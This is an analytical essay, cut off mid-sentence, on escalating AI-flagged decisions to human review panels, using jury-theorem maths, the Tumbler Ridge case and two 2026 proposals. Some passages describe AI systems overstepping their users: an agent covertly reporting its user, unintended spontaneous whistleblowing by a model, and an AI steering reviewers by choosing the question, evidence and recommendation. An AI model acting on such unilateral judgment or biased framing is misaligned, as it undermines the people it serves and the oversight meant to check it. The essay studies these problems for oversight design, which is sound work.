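# Escalating AI-flagged decisions to panels of independent human reviewers

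## What does it mean to send a flagged decision to a panel?

Escalation to a human panel is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that assist people with high-stakes decisions. The person or body that such a system normally serves is its *principal*. A *flag* is the system's statement that a particular decision by the principal may cause grave harm, such as starting an epidemic or putting a government beyond the reach of its own courts. *Escalation* means sending the flagged decision to other people to judge, instead of blocking it or letting it pass.

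A flagged decision goes to other people because the AI may be wrong. Suppose the director of a national laboratory decides to publish the full genetic sequence of a newly found virus so that vaccine makers elsewhere can start work. The AI system preparing the publication flags it on the ground that the sequence would help someone build the virus. Publishing could lead to a great many deaths if the flag is right, and so could the delay if it is wrong. If the AI could only issue a warning, the director could read it and publish anyway, so the protection would depend entirely on her willingness to listen. If the AI had a veto, the sequence would remain unpublished and nobody could correct the AI's mistake. Under escalation, the director cannot dismiss the flag herself, and the AI does not make the final decision.

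Any such arrangement can fail by blocking a harmless or beneficial decision (a *mistaken override*) or by releasing a dangerous one (a *miss*). An invented example, with numbers generous to the AI, shows how a panel affects both. Suppose one decision in a thousand is dangerous, and the AI flags 99% of the dangerous decisions and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 decisions, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so roughly nine flags in ten are false alarms. If each flag were a veto, there would be 999 mistaken overrides and one miss. If a panel reviewed the flagged decisions instead, and judged 90% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones correctly, mistaken overrides would fall to about 100, but misses would rise to about 11.

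Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a miss is than a mistaken override, and with catastrophes it can be enormously worse. A panel that sees only flagged decisions can remove blocks but never add them, so it can reduce misses compared with a warning, which the principal might have ignored, but not compared with a veto.

### From flag to appeal

An escalation has seven steps, and a designer has a choice to make at each.

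1. The AI raises the flag. It identifies the decision, the harm it predicts and its grounds.
2. A *hold* begins: a temporary stop on the decision while the panel considers it. Holds are not free. In the virus example, every week of hold is a week without vaccine work.
3. Someone compiles the case file, which might contain the AI's reasons, the principal's reply and the underlying evidence. Whoever does this controls the *framing*, meaning the choice of question, options, evidence and wording through which the case reaches the reviewers.
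4. Someone selects the reviewers, by appointment, by lot from a larger pool, or by sending every case to a standing body. A principal who can influence this step has an easy route to *capture*, which is a panel's coming to serve the party it is meant to check.
5. The panel votes. To *uphold* the flag is to block the decision; to *release* is to let the decision go ahead. The *threshold*, written k of n, is the number of votes k that a panel of n members needs to uphold. A *quorum* is the smallest number of members who must take part for the ruling to be valid.
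6. If the panel does not rule, the *default* determines what happens to the decision. When the default is to block, a panel that never meets amounts to a veto. When it is to release, the same panel amounts to a warning with a delay attached.
7. The losing side may appeal to a further body, if the rules provide one.

### Automatic referral and review on appeal

Under *automatic referral*, every flag goes through these steps, and the AI never blocks anything for longer than the hold. Under *review on appeal*, the AI's block takes effect at once and stays in effect, and people look at the case only if the overruled person asks.

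In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) argued for review on appeal, using mostly medical examples such as the allocation of donor organs. They argued that experts are expensive and scarce, so having them check every output loses much of what automation saves. Appeals also bring in new information, since a patient knows things about her own case that a routine checker would overlook, and she may draw attention to a variable that the model lacks. The chance to appeal gives those affected a voice and some trust in the process. Reviewers can also weigh moral considerations more carefully on appeal than a designer could program in advance. The final argument is a problem for supporters of panels, because it holds that people who take part at the first stage often make the decision worse, as human judges tend to be less reliable than algorithms.

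People can notice the rare, decisive fact that no statistical model includes. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a professor's trip to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken. In a similar example from organ allocation, an algorithm sensibly considers the distance between donor and recipient, but a human reviewer sees that Hawaii is so remote that the usual weighting may give the wrong answer.

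Much then depends on the rules of the appeal, which Cohen and colleagues borrow from American courts. Reviewers can decide a case afresh (*de novo*) or overturn the AI only for clear error. Cohen and colleagues suggest deferring to the AI where the question is purely one of accuracy, and deciding afresh where the model may be unfair or badly specified. A flag about a catastrophe mixes the two, because reviewers must forecast whether the published sequence would help someone build the virus and make a value judgment about whether faster vaccines justify that risk. The panel might also choose which cases to hear, as the US Supreme Court mostly does. Fees or penalties might deter frivolous appeals, and free assistants might help people who could not otherwise appeal.

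Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that there is little direct evidence comparing such arrangements, and their argument only partly applies to a flagged principal. Their typical appellant is a patient facing an institution, whereas the principal of a high-stakes AI system may be a minister or a chief executive, whom a fee will not deter. Also, a director whose publication the AI has blocked will complain, but nobody appeals when the AI lets a dangerous decision through, since the people in danger usually do not know about it. Appeals might not even save reviewers much time, because if nine flags in ten are false, as in the invented numbers above, most overruled principals have good reason to appeal.

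### Independent of whom?

A panel is a check only if its members can reach a conclusion that someone involved doesn't want. This requires them to be independent of the principal, the AI, and one another.

Reviewers are independent of the principal if the principal cannot appoint, pay, promote or dismiss them, or decide what they see. They are independent of the AI if they can learn about the case from some source other than the AI's own account. They are independent of one another if one member's mistake does not make the others more likely to make the same mistake. When members tend to go wrong in the same cases, their errors are *correlated*, and adding members helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

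A panel can be completely independent of the principal but not of the AI, or the reverse. Suppose the director's case goes to five virologists at foreign universities who have never met her and owe her nothing. They are busy, and each reads only the two-page summary that the AI wrote to explain its flag. If the summary leaves out that a rival laboratory published most of the sequence last month, all five will miss it. Now suppose instead that the director's own department heads review the case. They spend a week with the raw data and ignore the summary, so they don't rely on the AI, but the director sets their budgets. Reading the evidence is also not enough to make reviewers independent of the AI if they see its answer first. In the legal experiments of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who gave a verdict before seeing a wrong AI assessment judged more accurately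 than people who saw the assessment first.

### Two proposals from 2026

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes something close to escalation. The soldiers and officials whom AI will replace help keep a government accountable, because they can refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out, as several South Korean commanders did in the constitutional crisis of 2024. AI systems that simply obey would remove that check, and perfect alignment would not help if the person they obey is staging a coup. One of the paper's proposed remedies is to automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies, ideally something like congressional committees or the FISA courts, which rule in secret on US government requests for intelligence surveillance.

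The idea takes up a single line, next to compulsory logging of government AI use and stronger protection for national security whistleblowers, so nearly every step of the procedure remains open. The two models, a FISA court and a congressional committee, would produce very different panels. Both sit outside the executive branch, which makes them largely independent of the principal. But a FISA court normally rules before surveillance starts, so the surveillance waits while the case is pending. A congressional committee mostly learns of an action, asks questions and perhaps cuts a budget, often after the event. The flag would also concern the AI's behaviour rather than a human decision, although the difference is slight when an AI is carrying out someone's unlawful order.

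*AIs as Whistleblowers* applies a similar idea inside AI companies, where AI systems do a growing share of the research and human staff may lose sight of the details. In its main example, an AI agent assigned to speed up a training pipeline finds that an outside account can read unreleased models. The agent traces that access to its own user and finds that the user also switched off the alerts for unauthorised access. It reports this to the company's designated reviewers without telling the user.

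The proposal includes draft wording for a model spec, a developer's document on how its models should behave. Before reporting, the AI should weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks context that only a human employee would have, and whether it can investigate without alerting anyone. In a second example, the AI notices that somebody has deleted three test cases from a safety evaluation with the note "remove flaky tests". It checks, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, and files no report.

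This differs from escalation because there is no hold. If the task itself is legitimate, the agent continues it while the reviewers investigate, and the proposal relies on secrecy instead of a hold. The proposal also leaves open who the reviewers should be. An internal channel can fail when the misconduct reaches high enough in the company, because the reviewers are then not independent of the principal. An external channel could expose company secrets, and it would soon lose credibility if it sent outsiders unreliable reports.

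Of the author's worries, false reports matter most for panels. AI systems may have less context than employees and worse calibration, so they could produce "an enormous number of false positives" that bury the real reports and waste the reviewers' time. This is the nine-in-ten problem again, and reviewers who have just dismissed nine false alarms may also struggle to take the tenth report seriously. The author advises acting on AI reports as little as possible while their reliability is uncertain. Developers have been cautious too. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.7 Opus, which the proposal quotes, describes the model's occasional spontaneous whistleblowing as unintended behaviour.

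### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI already uses something like escalation for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. An automated system flags cases, including one that ended in a massacre, and people review them and decide whether to tell the police.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had detected her account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said human reviewers then had to determine whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the case warranted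 a referral to law enforcement. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

OpenAI's employees argued about the case more than the letter conveys. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior management to contact Canadian police. Management declined. A spokeswoman said the standard at the time was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

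The plaintiffs and OpenAI dispute who made the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, reported on thirty complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but were overruled by Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations. One complaint makes the allegation against Lehane or someone in his chain of command only "on information and belief", and also alleges that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, denied that public relations played a role, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.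 Altman has apologised to the town for the failure to alert police. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for some redactions and the passages on weapons and explosives, so outsiders should soon be able to compare much of what Van Rootselaar wrote with what the company decided.

In escalation terms, this was a miss at the human stage, because the automated system flagged the account and people released it. The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. It is hard to say how unreasonable it was in June 2025 without knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and nobody can know what the police would have done with a referral.

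OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will treat the risk as imminent, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol. The stated standard has barely changed. It is still "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), but the evidence needed to meet it is different. In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months" earlier, so some of the loosening may well have come before the shooting. If so, reviewing old cases under the new criteria might have caught this one. Neither O'Leary nor the April post mentions such a review.

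Under the present procedure, as described in the April post, automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context and can dismiss it, act on it or escalate it. A small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria for the level of risk, after which OpenAI may notify the police. Mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped to refine the criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. They appear to be advisers, as OpenAI does not describe them as having a vote. Here too, users can appeal against a ban, but the post describes no way for anyone to appeal against a decision *not* to refer.

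The looser criteria should produce fewer misses and more mistaken referrals, but the published figures cannot confirm either. OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police or other authorities from July to September 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, expects the first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and it may give a fuller account. One of the two cases that OpenAI cited as evidence of success concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him with an electronic tag on 13 August, so his arrest was in June, before the quarter began. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that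 OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

The flagged party at Tumbler Ridge, Van Rootselaar, was a user and not the company's own principal, and could not dismiss a reviewer or rewrite the file. The reviewers were therefore independent of the person they were reviewing, but not of the company, which ran the AI, paid their salaries and risked an outcry over either privacy or silence, depending on the decision. The plaintiffs and Kwon disagree about which executives were involved, but on both accounts the decision stayed inside OpenAI. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are people who profit from them. If the flagged decision had been an executive's own, the reviewers might have reported to the person under review.

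The reviewers were more independent of the AI than of one another. Staff considered the actual conversations and did not have to rely on a classifier's judgment. But about a dozen colleagues discussed the case under a single company standard, and if that standard required the wrong evidence, it misled all of them. Some still wanted to call the police, but neither O'Leary nor The Decoder describes a vote, and without one their dissent was only advice to management.

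## How much do more reviewers add if they make the same mistakes?

The hypothetical panel that cut 999 mistaken overrides to about 100 judged 90% of flagged cases correctly. Nine reviewers who are each right only 70% of the time can also reach about 90% by simple majority vote, provided that their errors are independent. If they tend to be wrong about the same cases, as a dozen colleagues applying one company standard may be, the panel's accuracy can fall most of the way back to 70%.

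The 90% comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter picks one answer and has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. The voters are independent, so the probability that one is right doesn't depend on whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as (odd-numbered) panels get larger, and it approaches 100%. If p is 70%, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with twenty-five.

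Independent errors are usually outvoted because most reviewers must err in the same case for the majority to be wrong. Each of the nine reviewers is wrong in three cases out of ten, so on average 2.7 of them are wrong about any given case, while the panel is wrong only if at least five are. If the reviewers err independently, this rarely happens. In a very large panel, the share of correct votes will almost always be close to 70%, so the majority will almost always be right.

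The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. In the virus case, the forecast of harm has a correct answer, but the decision also involves a value judgment, and philosophers disagree about whether value judgments can be correct. Vague questions are also a problem, because reviewers asked whether a decision is "acceptable" may be answering different questions.

### The effective number of reviewers

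The correlation ρ between two reviewers' votes, scored as right or wrong, is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. If every pair in a panel of n has the same correlation, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the *effective number* of reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many independent opinions a team of AI agents is worth. When ρ is 0.25, nine reviewers have an effective number of three. A hundred reviewers raise it only to 3.9, and no panel can exceed 1/ρ, which is four.

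The nine reviewers are "effectively" three only in the sense that their share of correct votes varies from case to case as much as it would in a panel of three independent reviewers. This is a good reason not to judge a panel by its size alone. But the formula doesn't include the reviewers' accuracy, and it doesn't give the probability that the majority is right, which also depends on how the errors come to be shared.

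### A panel that copies the AI's brief

Reviewers can make the same mistakes because they copy the same source. In the *opinion leader model*, which goes back to *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989), each voter copies one outside source with probability π and otherwise judges alone. *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) used opinion leaders to assess the populist approach to interpreting constitutions, and allowed the leader to be more or less accurate than the voters. For an escalation panel, the natural opinion leader is the AI's brief, which is its written account of the case and its recommendation.

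*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) derives what this copying implies for ρ. If the brief is exactly as accurate as the reviewers, so that both are right with probability p, a single vote is right with probability πp + (1 − π)p = p. Copying therefore leaves each reviewer's accuracy unchanged, so nobody could detect it from one reviewer's track record.

Now take two reviewers. With probability π² they both copy, and then they are both right whenever the brief is, which has probability p. Otherwise at least one of them judges alone, and the chance that both are right is p × p. Altogether:

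P(both right) = π²p + (1 − π²)p² = p² + π²p(1 − p)

If the two votes were independent, this probability would be p². The excess, π²p(1 − p), is the covariance of the two votes. Dividing it by the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), gives the correlation, ρ = π². Reviewers who copy half the time therefore have a correlation of only 0.25, which might seem too small to worry about.

To see how this affects the panel of nine, suppose each reviewer copies the brief half the time, and the AI and each reviewer are right 70% of the time.

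- When the brief is right, each vote is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the majority is right 99.4% of the time.
- When the brief is wrong, a vote is right only if the reviewer judges alone and judges well, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The majority is then right just 17.2% of the time.

Weighting these by 70% and 30% gives 74.8%, compared with 90.1% for the independent panel. Eight extra reviewers have bought less than five percentage points over a single one. Adding still more makes it worse:

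| Reviewers | Majority right if independent | Majority right if each copies half the time | Effective number at ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 2 |
| 5 | 84% | 75% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 3 |
| 25 | 98% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Very large | 100% | 70% | 4 |

The copying panel is most accurate with five members. When the brief is right, even a small panel nearly always agrees with it, so adding members helps little. When the brief is wrong, only about 35% of the votes will be right, so a small panel sometimes reaches a correct majority by luck, but a large one hardly ever does. As the panel grows, it gets closer to being right exactly when the AI is.

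For a large panel to outvote a wrong brief, more than half of the votes must be right in spite of it, so the condition is

(1 − π)p > 1/2

or equivalently π < 1 − 1/(2p), which is how Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, state it. With p at 70%, the critical π is about 0.29. With p at 55% it is only 0.09, and even infallible reviewers must copy less than half the time. Below the critical value the jury theorem's promise survives: if our reviewers copied a fifth of the time, nine of them would be right 86% of the time and a very large panel would be right almost always. In terms of correlation, the critical value for 70% reviewers is 0.29 squared, or about 0.08. I think most people would read a correlation of 0.08 as practically independent. (How often real reviewers copy is a matter for experiments on deference.)

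The effective number does not capture this drop in accuracy. For the panel of nine it is three, and three independent reviewers would be right 78% of the time, which is more than three points above the panel's true accuracy. For a very large panel the effective number is four, which also gives 78% if a coin toss breaks ties, but the true figure is 70%. Beyond five members, the effective number keeps rising while accuracy falls.

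The majority's accuracy also doesn't depend on ρ alone. Imagine a second panel of nine whose members judge independently in three cases out of four and all copy the brief in the fourth. Each is still right 70% of the time and each pair still has a correlation of 0.25, but the majority is now right 85% of the time instead of 75%. Pairwise correlation measures how often two reviewers err together, but the majority is wrong only when at least five do. *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* (Kaniovski, 2009) proves that, for juries of any size, some voting patterns exist in which pairwise correlation makes no difference to the majority's accuracy. A designer therefore needs to know where the correlation comes from as well as how large it is.

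### What if the AI is better than the reviewers?

*Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) shows that a more accurate leader can make a large group less accurate if more people copy that leader. People presumably do copy good sources more often than poor ones, and it is sensible for an individual to copy a source more accurate than they are. In the paper's example, voters are right 55% of the time. If a leader who is right 60% of the time influences 5% of votes, a large enough electorate is almost certain to be right. If a leader who is right 80% of the time influences 20% of votes, the electorate is right only when the leader is.

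Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewers in the panel of nine still copy it half the time. The majority is then right 91% of the time, only slightly more often than the AI alone or nine independent reviewers with no AI, who would each be right 90% of the time. The panel is meant to correct the AI's mistakes, but it corrects only 17% of them, whereas independent reviewers would correct 90%.

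This doesn't show up in the correlation. When the leader's accuracy q differs from the voters' accuracy p, Karge finds that ρ = π²q(1 − q) / (μ(1 − μ)), where μ = πq + (1 − π)p is the accuracy of a single vote. Here μ is 0.8, and ρ drops from 0.25 to 0.14 even though the reviewers copy as often as before. A more accurate AI produces less correlation for the same amount of copying, because it makes fewer errors for the reviewers to share.

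The brief normally supports the flag, so in the cases that reach the panel it is right only as often as the flags are, which was about one time in ten in the earlier invented example. Nine independent reviewers would mistakenly block about 99 of the 999 harmless decisions. If each copied the brief half the time, they would block about 827, but they would release fewer than one of the 99 dangerous decisions instead of about ten. The panel would then work almost like the veto it was meant to replace. Real reviewers would probably notice that most flags are false and copy the brief less, though they might then start dismissing flags out of habit, which is another shared error.

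### Errors that reviewers share without copying

Neither removing the AI's brief nor using a secret ballot would make reviewers independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent just because the voters don't influence one another. Anything that affects several votes at once, such as a hot room, can correlate them.

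Reviewers judging the virus sequence are most likely to make the same mistakes because they had the same training. Virologists who learned the same methods may all underrate what an amateur could do with a sequence, and they may share a professional interest in open publication. Reviewers who follow the same news will have the same recent scare in mind. Colleagues at one institute have often formed their views on a question together, years before the case arrives. Reviewers who consult their own AI tools instead of the AI's brief may still get the same mistake if those tools run on the same model or a similar one.

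Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how severe that last problem can be. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one small open model agreed almost completely before any discussion (0.97, where 1 is full agreement). After debate, the answers from thirty copies were about as varied as those from 1.2 independent agents. Changing how the agents communicated did not help, but mixing three model families did. High agreement does not necessarily mean shared error, since agents can also agree on the right answer, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. Still, if five reviewers consult the same AI assistant, its answers should not count as five independent opinions.

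Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, describes Dietrich and List's result that if all voters draw on the same small set of unreliable sources, even a huge number of them cannot be more reliable than those sources. Likewise, the foreign virologists who read only the AI's two-page summary cannot be more reliable than that summary, however many are recruited.

A reviewer who is right 70% of the time can still be misled by a bad summary, because 70% is an average over many cases, some with good evidence and some with misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Each juror will probably be wrong in that case, however good she is in general, so adding jurors makes the wrong verdict *more* likely. *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet*, by Owen, Grofman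 and Feld, proves that if voters are independent, a large group whose average accuracy is below one half is almost certain to be wrong.

### Mixing backgrounds

If reviewers with similar backgrounds make similar mistakes, an obvious remedy is to choose reviewers with different backgrounds. In support of this, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that voters need not be independent for a large majority to be reliable, as long as the *average* correlation over all pairs is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give his lower bound on the probability that the majority is right as d²/(σ² + d²), where d is the expected number of correct votes beyond half the panel and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. Correlation increases σ², which lowers the bound.

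This guarantee is nearly useless for a small panel. It is only 63% for the nine independent reviewers, who actually achieve 90%, and 36% for the nine who copy, who achieve 75%. But because it depends on the average over pairs of reviewers, a designer can raise the guarantee by choosing members who rely on different sources, without changing how any of them work.

Suppose the nine reviewers are three virologists, three public health officials and three security specialists. Each still copies half the time, but now from the prevailing view in her own field. The three prevailing views are independent of one another, and each is right 70% of the time. Only 9 of the 36 pairs of reviewers now share a source, so the average correlation falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. The majority is right 85% of the time, up from 75% when all nine shared one source. For a very large panel, the same change raises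 accuracy from 70% to 97%, because the majority is wrong only when all three prevailing views are wrong.

This depends on the three fields being independent. If all nine people start from the same AI brief, most of the gain disappears, whatever their fields. Pivato extends Ladha's result to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance between voters shrinks as the group grows. That can happen when people are influenced mainly by a few acquaintances, but not when everyone reads the same document, because each new reviewer is as correlated with the others as the last one was.

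Arrhenius and Markström point out that panels do better when reviewers' errors are negatively correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong in different cases, than when their errors are independent. They give an extreme example in which a bare majority is right every time, but its members change from case to case. In a panel of nine, each person would be right only 56% of the time, and the panel would never be wrong. Nobody can assemble such a panel, but pairing an official whose career suffers from delays with one whose career suffers from outbreaks should make them less likely to be wrong in the same cases.

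### Diversity against competence

People usually object to mixed panels because some members will know less about the case. The worked example shows how much individual accuracy a panel can lose before independence stops making up for it. A panel of nine experts who copy half the time is right 75% of the time. Nine fully independent reviewers would match them if each were right about 61% of the time, so replacing the experts with independent people is worthwhile if it lowers individual accuracy by less than nine points. If each replacement is right only 55% of the time, the panel is right 62% of the time, which is worse than asking one expert.

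Adding weaker members to strong ones can backfire in the same way. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. Their majority is right 87.7% of the time, so it would be better to ask one of the two experts and send everyone else home. (Giving the experts' votes more weight raises the figure to 92.7%, but then somebody must know who the experts are.)

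Time is also part of the trade-off, because a hold cannot last forever and reviewers cost money. Arrhenius and Markström compare one person who spends a fixed budget of hours studying a question with three people who each get a third of those hours. In their simplest model, accuracy starts at 50% and rises steadily with study. If the full budget brings one person to 80%, a third of it brings each of the three to 60%, and their majority is right only 65% of the time. The three can do better only if they learn more than twice as fast as the individual, which is possible if they teach one another or divide up the work.

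Large panels can also worsen their members' judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in a big group may feel less responsible and put in less effort, and that discussion becomes harder. Discussion spreads both knowledge and errors, so it matters whether members vote before or after it. In Angere, Olsson and Genot's computer simulations of deliberating juries, members beyond the first 12 to 15 added almost nothing under majority rule.

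A diverse panel can still be competent. A virologist and a security specialist may each be right 70% of the time about whether a sequence is dangerous, but for different reasons. When the flagged decision is technical, reviewers who each understand a different part of the problem and have enough time to study it should do better than a cross-section of the public reading a summary for an hour.

### Estimating the correlation from past cases

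This would be easier to apply if a designer could measure ρ. In principle, that takes past cases in which the right answer later became known and every reviewer's vote was recorded. Two independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time will agree in 58% of cases, since they are both right in 49% and both wrong in 9%. If they actually agree in 68.5%, the excess is 10.5 points out of a possible 42, so ρ is 0.25. Two very accurate reviewers will also agree nearly all the time, so a designer can't tell from the votes alone whether reviewers agree because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

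Estimating ρ precisely takes many settled cases. If the nine reviewers in the worked example had voted on twenty settled cases, and their accuracy were known exactly, the 95% range for ρ would be roughly 0.05 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether the panel is above or below the critical value of 0.08. A hundred cases would narrow the range to about 0.16 to 0.34. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of at most five AI agents to predict how thirty would behave, with an average error of 12% or less, but they had hundreds of questions with known answers.

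Catastrophes don't provide comparable evidence. Dangerous decisions are rare, and when a panel upholds a flag, the decision doesn't go ahead, so there is usually no way to find out whether the panel was right. A released decision that does no harm isn't clear evidence either, because it may have been a dangerous gamble that happened to turn out well. The settled cases will therefore mostly be released decisions with undramatic results.

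Designers could instead use routine cases or exercises with known answers, either of which would expose a panel that always copies the AI's brief. But correlation in routine cases may be a poor guide to correlation in unfamiliar ones. Virologists who judge familiar pathogens from their own experience may all rely on the AI's brief when a pathogen is new to them. Their record on familiar pathogens would show a correlation near zero and would include none of the cases in which they copy the brief.

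## Do reviewers simply adopt the AI's account of the case?

The worked examples are based on the assumption that reviewers copy the AI's brief half the time. Nobody has measured how often this happens on an escalation panel. Even if it were rare, the panel would not be independent of the AI, because reviewers who reject its recommendation can still be answering a question it wrote, using evidence it selected.

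### The framing argument

Suppose a fungal disease is destroying a country's wheat, and the agriculture minister decides to release an engineered bacterium that kills the fungus. The AI system preparing the release flags the decision because the bacterium might spread to wild grassland and kill soil fungi that other plants need. The argument that the panel will adopt the AI's account of this case has five premises.

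1. The AI chooses which decisions to flag. It flags the bacterium, but it did not flag the minister's earlier decision to spray the wheat belt with a fungicide that also kills soil fungi. The panel can block the bacterium and cannot block the fungicide, so a vote for caution may simply lead to more spraying.
2. The AI writes the question. "Could the bacterium spread beyond the treated fields?" is easy to answer, since almost any bacterium could. "Would the release do more harm than losing the harvest?" is much harder, and the same reviewers might answer it in the minister's favour.
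3. The AI selects the evidence and the options. The file contains a greenhouse study in which the bacterium survived in untreated soil. It omits a field trial abroad in which the bacterium died out within weeks of leaving the crop. It also offers only two options, release or no release, although the minister could start with one isolated valley.
4. The AI suggests a verdict. The brief ends with a recommendation to uphold, and reviewers who know this may read the greenhouse study as confirmation.
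5. Reviewers who start from this file can correct errors inside the account, but not errors in it. If the brief gives the survival time as fourteen months and the study's own table gives four, a careful reviewer will notice, because she has both numbers in front of her. Nothing in the file would lead her to the missing field trial.

If all five premises hold, the verdict depends mainly on choices that the AI made before the panel met, however diligent the reviewers are.

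The first premise is the hardest to avoid because the panel sees only flagged decisions. A principal could exploit this by tampering with the AI so that it flags nothing. The next three describe powers that a designer could give to someone else. The fifth is too strong. A plant pathologist on the panel may remember the field trial, and the minister has good reason to mention it in her reply, which belongs in the case file. The AI's account limits reviewers only if they know little else about the subject and hear from nobody with other information. That could still happen if, for instance, the minister's staff used the same AI system to write her reply.

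Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence for the fifth premise in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule for what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

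Participants were good at finding slips but poor at finding substantive mistakes, even with all the information they needed in front of them. A missing document would presumably be even harder to notice. But the study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate the influence of the AI's figure from the difficulty of the question, since some participants would have got the rules wrong on their own.

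### When is agreeing with the AI a mistake?

A reviewer who agrees with the AI may still be using her own judgment, since it is sensible to follow an adviser with a better record.

Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and two reviewers each overrule it ten times. The first overrules it in exactly the ten cases where it is wrong, so she is right every time. The second overrules it in ten cases at random, so on average she corrects one error, introduces nine new ones, and is right in 82 cases. Both agree with the AI 90% of the time, so the agreement rate can't show whether review is a useful check. That depends on how often reviewers correct the AI when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

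The second half of that test is easy to forget. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make human overseers aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may respond by designing systems that encourage overseers to overcorrect, and suggests that the Act may implicitly favor this error because it keeps decisions in human hands. On an escalation panel, a reviewer who overrules a correct flag to prove her independence lets a dangerous decision through.

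### Experiments with planted errors

An experimenter can apply this test directly by giving people advice known to be wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

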